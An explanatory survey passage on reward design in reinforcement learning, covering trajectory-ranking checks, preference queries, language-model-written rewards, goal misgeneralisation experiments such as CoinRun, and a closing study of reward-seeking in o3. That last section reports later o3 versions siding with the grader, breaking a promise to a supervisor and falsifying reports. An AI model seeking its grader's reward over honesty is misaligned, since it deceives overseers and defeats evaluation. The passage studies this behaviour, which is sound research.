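Value iteration is impractical in most realistic environments. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check on reward functions that doesn't require a solvable environment or a trained agent. A person ranks some recorded trajectories, and the check measures how well that ranking agrees with the ranking by discounted return under the proposed reward.

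This turns a trajectory ordering, one of the three kinds of task in Abel and colleagues' theory, into a practical test. The trajectories may have different lengths, and a reward that gets most of the ranking right earns partial credit. The score, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is Kendall's tau-b again:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only for the person.

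The textbook grid with the goal and the fire is a small example, here with an agent that never slips and a discount factor of 0.9. The table lists four trajectories from best to worst in the designer's opinion, with their returns under four reward functions. All four reward functions give +1 for entering the goal. The second gives nothing for entering the fire, and the others give −1.

| Trajectory | No other rewards | No fire penalty | −1 for every other step | 0.3 for every other move right |
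|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up the left side and along the top to the goal, 5 steps | 0.66 | 0.66 | −2.78 | 1.12 |
| Waits 4 steps, then the same route | 0.43 | 0.43 | −5.27 | 0.73 |
| Waits 10 steps at the start | 0 | 0 | −6.51 | 0 |
| Right, right, up, then right into the fire | −0.73 | 0 | −3.44 | −0.16 |
| **Score σ** | **1** | **0.91** | **0.33** | **1** |

Four trajectories form six pairs. With the step penalty, the reward ranks burning above both waiting and the slow route, so P = 4, Q = 2 and the score is 2/6. Without a fire penalty, waiting and burning tie, so P = 5, X₀ = 1 and the score is 5/√(6 × 5) ≈ 0.91. The second score is high even though the reward makes burning no worse than waiting, because every pair counts equally, however much it matters to the designer.

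The last column shows a more serious gap. The reward for moving right gets a perfect score because it ranks all four trajectories correctly, but none of them includes an agent stepping right and left forever. That behaviour collects 1.58, more than the quick route to the goal, so an optimal agent would never finish. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking widely different trajectories, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards, which makes such gaps less likely but can't rule them out.

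A reward function can also rank single trajectories correctly and still lead an agent to take more risk than people want. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which is the right order. But a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so an agent maximising this reward would choose it over staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked. The metric can detect this mismatch if the person also ranks lotteries over trajectories. Adding the 90/10 lottery to the three outcomes lowers the score from 1 to 0.67.

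The score doesn't measure how fast agents learn. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, over infinite horizons, potential-based shaping never changes the score when the trajectories being compared have the same distribution of start states. Under those conditions, the original and shaped rewards in Devidze's four-room grid would get the same score, although agents learned over a thousand times as fast with the shaped one.

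### Does the score help people choose?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the metric with 11 practitioners in the Hungry Thirsty grid. Participants saw two reward functions at a time and had to choose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward function did better on the task's own score, averaged over three learning algorithms and many settings.

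| What participants saw | Correct choices | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also the alignment score | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also a plot of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The researchers produced the "expert" ranking by counting each trajectory's steps without hunger, rather than by asking a person. They later used the same measure to decide which reward was better. The result therefore shows that an exactly correct ranking of 12 trajectories can predict which of two rewards trains better agents. People make mistakes when they rank trajectories, and ranking takes them time that the study didn't count.

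A follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, removed both simplifications. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips. Five participants saw only the returns their weights gave the clips, and the other six also saw the alignment score. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and ran 125 test landings. The craft touched down on the pad in 63% of landings for the group that saw the score and 20% for the group that didn't.

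The difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test, but it is based on very few people. The group without the score averaged 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. With five people and success rates between 0 and 1, that is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If a second person's reward in that group had worked, the gap would have been half as large.

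### Finding the weights by asking questions

Participants in the Lunar Lander study adjusted their reward weights more than 40 times on average, so it makes sense to let a computer find the weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) treats this search as a feasibility problem. The reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable outcomes, and each judgment of which of two trajectories is better rules out some of the possible weights.

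Suppose a route planner's reward depends only on travel time and cost. The only unknown is then how many dollars a minute is worth. If someone would pay $10 to save 20 minutes, a minute is worth at least $0.50. If they wouldn't pay $20, it is worth at most $1. The next question should be whether they would pay $15, because either answer halves the remaining range. Four such questions narrow the range to about three cents per minute.

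With more outcomes, each answer gives a linear inequality on the weights, as in Abel and colleagues' program for trajectory orderings, and the possible weights form a region with flat sides. Existing algorithms find a point near the middle of this region and ask a question that divides the region there. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of outcomes and κ increases with the precision required. It doesn't depend on the size of the environment, because the unknowns are a few weights instead of a reward for every state and action.

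Shi and Knox stress that the answers can never contradict each other, because every question is about weights that earlier answers haven't ruled out. But this also means that later answers can't reveal an earlier mistake. If a minute is worth $0.90 to someone who mistakenly rejects the $15 offer, the method will search only between $0.50 and $0.75, and all later answers will fit that range.

The trajectories are also invented to fit the question, so they may describe outcomes that no policy can produce. Shi and Knox take the bound on the number of questions from earlier work on these algorithms. They don't test the method on people or train agents on the resulting rewards.

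### Language models as reward designers

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) give a language model a sentence such as "Walk forward with a trot gait." The model writes a reward as computer code, and PPO trains a new agent on it. A second model watches videos of the agent and describes what is wrong. The system stores every attempt in a tree, so it can go back to an earlier reward if a change makes things worse.

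The ROOT study compared ROOT with five earlier systems on seven tasks for simulated robots and judged the final agents in three ways. A formula measured movement in the simulator, such as which feet touched the ground together. Three video-language models not used in the search rated the agents from 1 to 5. For three of the tasks, people watched two unlabelled videos and chose the one that better matched the description.

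The model panel gave ROOT an average of 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier system. People preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, leaving out ties. But the judges sometimes disagreed sharply, as these cases show:

| Task | System | Simulator formula | Model panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot trots | ROOT | 86.8% | 4.67 |
| | LAPP | 0.0% | 3.94 |
| Ant-like robot crawls sideways like a crab | ROOT | 47.7% | 4.44 |
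| | Text2Reward | 65.2% | 2.72 |
| Ant-like robot creeps like a spider | ROOT | 35.5% | 3.89 |
| | LAPP | 54.4% | 3.89 |

Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude from the trotting result that video ratings can't establish correct coordination. But the trotting formula multiplies scores for staying upright, speed, foot contacts and smoothness, so a robot with the right gait at the wrong speed could score close to zero. The formula isn't obviously a better measure of coordination than the video ratings.

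The human comparisons don't resolve the disagreement either, because they pool all the earlier systems. People could prefer ROOT overall and still prefer Text2Reward's crab. The paper's error margins come from repeated tests of one finished agent, so they don't show whether a second search would find an equally good reward.

The stored attempts and the video feedback both seem to matter. On three tasks, the average result on the simulator formulas fell from 51% to 11% when the system couldn't consult earlier attempts, and to 2% when it also had no video feedback.

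Other evaluations rely on a benchmark's own score. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds rewards from reusable pieces of code. The paper reports improvements over earlier systems of 25.2% on movement tasks and 6.6% on manipulation tasks, measured only by each task's fitness function.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested whether such scores reflect what people want. It compared six published systems on 21 tasks, with the same language model writing the rewards and nearly the same amount of training for all but one system. Two of the researchers then watched videos of trained agents and rated whether each had completed its task. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark score depended heavily on the kind of task:

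| Benchmark | Correlation with human completion ratings |
|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers) | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot assists a patient) | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks, crawls) | 0.26 |

On HumanoidBench, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training was the cause, the researchers hand-wrote two simple programs, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much, so the reward itself does not distinguish walking and crawling from other movements.

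On Assistax, an agent that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so human raters and video-language models could both miss this. The study had only two raters, both among its authors, but the scripted programs and the force measurement don't depend on their opinion.

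The study also measured how far the written rewards were from the benchmark's own reward, which the language model never saw. Over five rounds of revision the agents improved, but on Meta-World the written rewards moved slightly further from the benchmark's on average. This distance had almost no correlation with an agent's score, which fits the finding from the small grids that many different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

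### Finding the cause of a failure

These tasks are much more realistic than the nine-cell grid, but their descriptions are less exact. In Abel and colleagues' experiment, anyone could count an agent's mistakes by comparing its policy with the list of acceptable ones. Hungry Thirsty has no such list, but its score defines success precisely, and value iteration can show whether a failure comes from the reward or the learner. A task described as "Walk forward with a trot gait" has neither a list of acceptable policies nor an agreed score.

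If a robot told to trot drags its hind legs instead, the reward may favour dragging, or PPO may have stopped before finding a better policy. A linear program can test whether a suitable reward exists, but it needs a list of acceptable policies.

The designer could often narrow down the cause by taking a recording of a good trot, perhaps from a hand-built controller, and computing its return under the written reward. If the dragging robot gets a higher return, the reward is wrong. If the good trot does, the reward ranks these two behaviours correctly and the agent has failed to find the better one.

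## When the environment changes after the reward is fixed

In the Hungry Thirsty experiment, at least 11 of the 30 participants wrote a reward function that worked with food and water in adjacent corners but failed with them in opposite corners. Giving one point for every step without hunger works in both layouts. But Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments and still have none that works in both.

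### The same actions with opposite effects

Their example has a start state and two rooms. Whatever the agent does first, it lands in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. The task is to take action A in room 1 and action B in room 2. In the first environment, A keeps the agent where it is and B moves it to the other room. In the second, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that follows the task therefore ends up staying in room 1 in the first environment and in room 2 in the second.

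The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state, which here means the room. Suppose each step in room 1 gives a reward of 1 and each step in room 2 gives a reward of −1. The table gives the value of each policy for a discount factor of 0.9, counted from the agent's arrival in its first room and averaged over the two rooms. The first letter of each policy's name is the action in room 1.

| Policy | A stays, B moves | B stays, A moves |
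|---|---|---|
| AB (the task) | 9 | −9 |
| AA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0 |
| BA | −9 | 9 |

A reward that makes AB the best policy in the environment where A means "stay" makes it the worst policy in the environment where B means "stay". Swapping the two rooms' rewards only swaps the results for the two environments. If both rooms give the same reward, all four policies tie.

The conflict disappears if the reward can depend on the action. The earlier construction, 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others, expresses the task in both environments. It also expresses any other list of allowed actions in every environment where all policies reach all states. For tasks of this kind, Alice therefore doesn't need to "know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit", although Abel and colleagues conclude that she must.

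They suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards that depend on actions and next states. A small calculation confirms this for policy orderings. In the earlier environment, where the agent alternates between Left and Right whatever it does, suppose Alice ranks AA highest and BB lowest, with AB and BA tied. If the agent starts in Left, the tie requires A's advantage over B to be 1.11 times as large in Right as in Left, because each reward in Right arrives one step later. If the agent starts in Right, A's advantage in Right must be 0.9 times its advantage in Left. No reward function can meet both requirements, even though only the starting point differs. In larger environments, even rankings without ties can conflict.

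Whether a reward function still works in a changed environment also depends on what the designer wants to keep the same. If Alice wants Bob to end up in room 1, the good policy is AB where A means "stay" and BA where B means "stay". A reward of 1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2 works in both environments, while the reward for particular actions fails in one of them. Rewards for outcomes tend to keep working when the effects of actions change, but rewards for actions do so only if the same actions are still the right ones.

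### One reward for a list of environments

If the designer knows every environment the agent might face, the linear program can search for one reward function that suits them all. The designer computes the visitation vectors separately for each environment, then puts the usual constraints for all the environments into one program with the same unknown rewards. If that program has no solution with a positive margin, no single reward function works for all of them.

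In the two-room example with state-only rewards, comparing AB with AA or BB gives one inequality for each environment:

4.5 · [R(room 1) − R(room 2)] ≥ ε, if A means "stay"

4.5 · [R(room 2) − R(room 1)] ≥ ε, if B means "stay"

Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the margin ε can't be positive.

The program stays manageable because it grows only in proportion to the number of environments. With one good policy and ten possible slip probabilities, the textbook grid would need 270 inequalities instead of 27, but still only 36 unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues state the result for a single task, but the designer could also supply a different list of good policies for each environment, as the room-1 version of the example requires.

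The method's guarantee covers only the environments on the list, though many other changes are harmless. For instance, rewarding the agent for being in room 1 keeps AB optimal even if actions sometimes fail, as long as A is still more likely than B to keep the agent in room 1 and B is still more likely than A to get it out of room 2. When the program finds no solution, the designer can let the agent observe which environment it is in. The two environments then have different states, so each can have its own rewards.

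A test in a single environment can't reveal these conflicts. An agent trained where A means "stay" would learn AB from the room-1 reward and get a perfect score.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the two-room example, the reward is wrong for the new environment. An agent can also fail in a new environment where the reward is still right, because it learned to pursue something that coincided with the reward during training. If the agent remains competent but pursues this other goal, researchers call the failure *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random has a capability failure instead.

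Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published the first experiments designed to show this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for getting the coin and no reward for anything else. They used PPO to train a neural network for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

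After training, the agent reliably reached the coin. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places in new levels. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The goal "reach the wall" would explain this behaviour as well as "go right", so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. The network also estimates how much reward will follow, and PPO uses this estimate to improve the agent's choices. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The agent's actions thus pointed to "go right" as its goal, while its value estimates pointed to "reach the wall", and neither pointed to the coin. Inspecting the estimates could not have replaced watching what the agent did.

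To see how much variety would prevent the failure, they trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins, and higher percentages reduced it further. The original agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that couldn't see it, so it may not have been entirely indifferent to the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that hiding the coin made almost no difference to the original agent's score. Agents they trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins everywhere.

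No change to the reward function could have fixed the original training. All possible levels can be treated as one large environment in which the agent starts only in levels with the coin at the end. A policy that seeks the coin and a policy that runs right can behave identically in those levels and differ only in levels the agent never sees. They then have the same start-state value under every reward function, like grid policies that differ only in unvisited cells. Here, what the agent does after training depends on which of the tied policies it learned.

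Unvisited states matter more for neural networks than for tables. A Q-learning agent's table entries for states it has never visited keep their initial values, so its behaviour there reflects those values, not a goal. A network has to extend what it learned to new images, and the rewards don't determine how. The high scores in Abel and colleagues' nine-cell grid are therefore evidence only about those nine cells, and an experiment with tables can't show what a network would do.

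### Other goals that fit the training

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in two other games. In a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. In a game that rewards using keys to open chests, they trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Keys had never earned a reward, but collecting them was a good strategy during training, when they were scarce.

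Shah and colleagues show that an agent can bring about an unfamiliar situation itself, even when the rules and the reward stay the same. In their Monster Gridworld, collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, colliding with a monster gives −1, and a shield destroys one monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so shields were valuable throughout training. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

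In another experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was receiving.

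These experiments prove that the failure is possible, but they aren't good evidence of how common it is. Shah and colleagues point out that they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce it.

### When a wrong goal survives training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute then loses at most α in average return. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that pursues the substitute.

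For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, and training produces an agent whose average return is within 2% of the best possible. An agent that always goes to the corner meets that standard. If the cheese is away from the corner in every level after training, that agent may get nothing. The theorem shows only that training can produce such an agent. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to change what most agents did.

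Their remedy is to change which levels the agent trains on. An agent's *regret* in a level is the best possible return there minus the agent's own. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret in most levels and a lot in the few where the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep presenting those few. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, the agent loses at most ε on average under any mix of levels from the same collection. When the agent can see which level it is in, this follows because the best policy has no regret in any level, so the minimum is zero and the trained agent's regret is at most ε in each level.

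In experiments with generated grid worlds, training on randomly sampled levels produced agents with the wrong goal. Methods that select levels by regret were more robust, but they sometimes failed too.

The guarantee holds only if the informative levels are available for training and the reward is correct in all of them. As in the problem of the two rooms, there may be no single reward function that is correct in every level. The levels also have to include the situations that will matter later, so training on more levels doesn't help if the coin is at the end of all of them.

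### Predicting what an agent will pursue

If the reward doesn't determine what an agent will pursue in a new environment, something else about its training must. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for patterns in what agents pursue by training 108 of them in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to reach a single kind of object, such as a red cross. The other 96 first learned to reach one object, then trained for a second stage on a separately chosen goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

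Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen before. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between objects in training. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score for that agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

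Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour in agents' choices. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The two studies used different mazes and objects, and Brown and Young found large differences even among individual shapes and colours, so neither result supports a general rule.

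The more important finding for reward design is that early goals persist. After the second stage, agents still preferred features of their first goal, even if the second goal had none of them. When the two goals shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's preferences considerably. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same reward in the same mazes and still have different preferences in other environments. Testing them in the final training environment shows whether they reach the current goal, but reveals little about what remains from the earlier one.

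### Teaching a model what its grader wants

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* usually scores its answers, and these scores are the reward. The model might learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model act alike and get the same scores as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

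Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by changing what it believes those preferences are. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Neither set described how a model should behave. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

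Reversing the preferences is essential. In early trials where the documents gave only one party's preference, models often assumed the other parties agreed, so it wasn't clear whom they were trying to please. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The documents described conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, fictional EU laws. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against all three. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at learning from documents, since that should have affected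 every pairing.

A further experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader wants the task completed and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
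| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone, because documents about honesty can make a model more honest no matter who they say supports it. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its original level. The difference was also larger for the late version in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

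Unlike the CoinRun agent, which ignored the reward's actual source, the late version of o3 followed the reward too closely. It resembles Bob, the ideal agent in Abel and colleagues' theory, who does whatever earns the most reward. Such an agent is honest when the grader rewards honesty, so a test with that grader would find nothing wrong. But it breaks its promises once it believes the grader rewards something else.

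Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests. The increase during training is therefore better supported than any claim about which party a single version of the model favours. The increase was clear in some coding tests but uncertain in others, and it was measured in one training run, mostly on short programming tasks.
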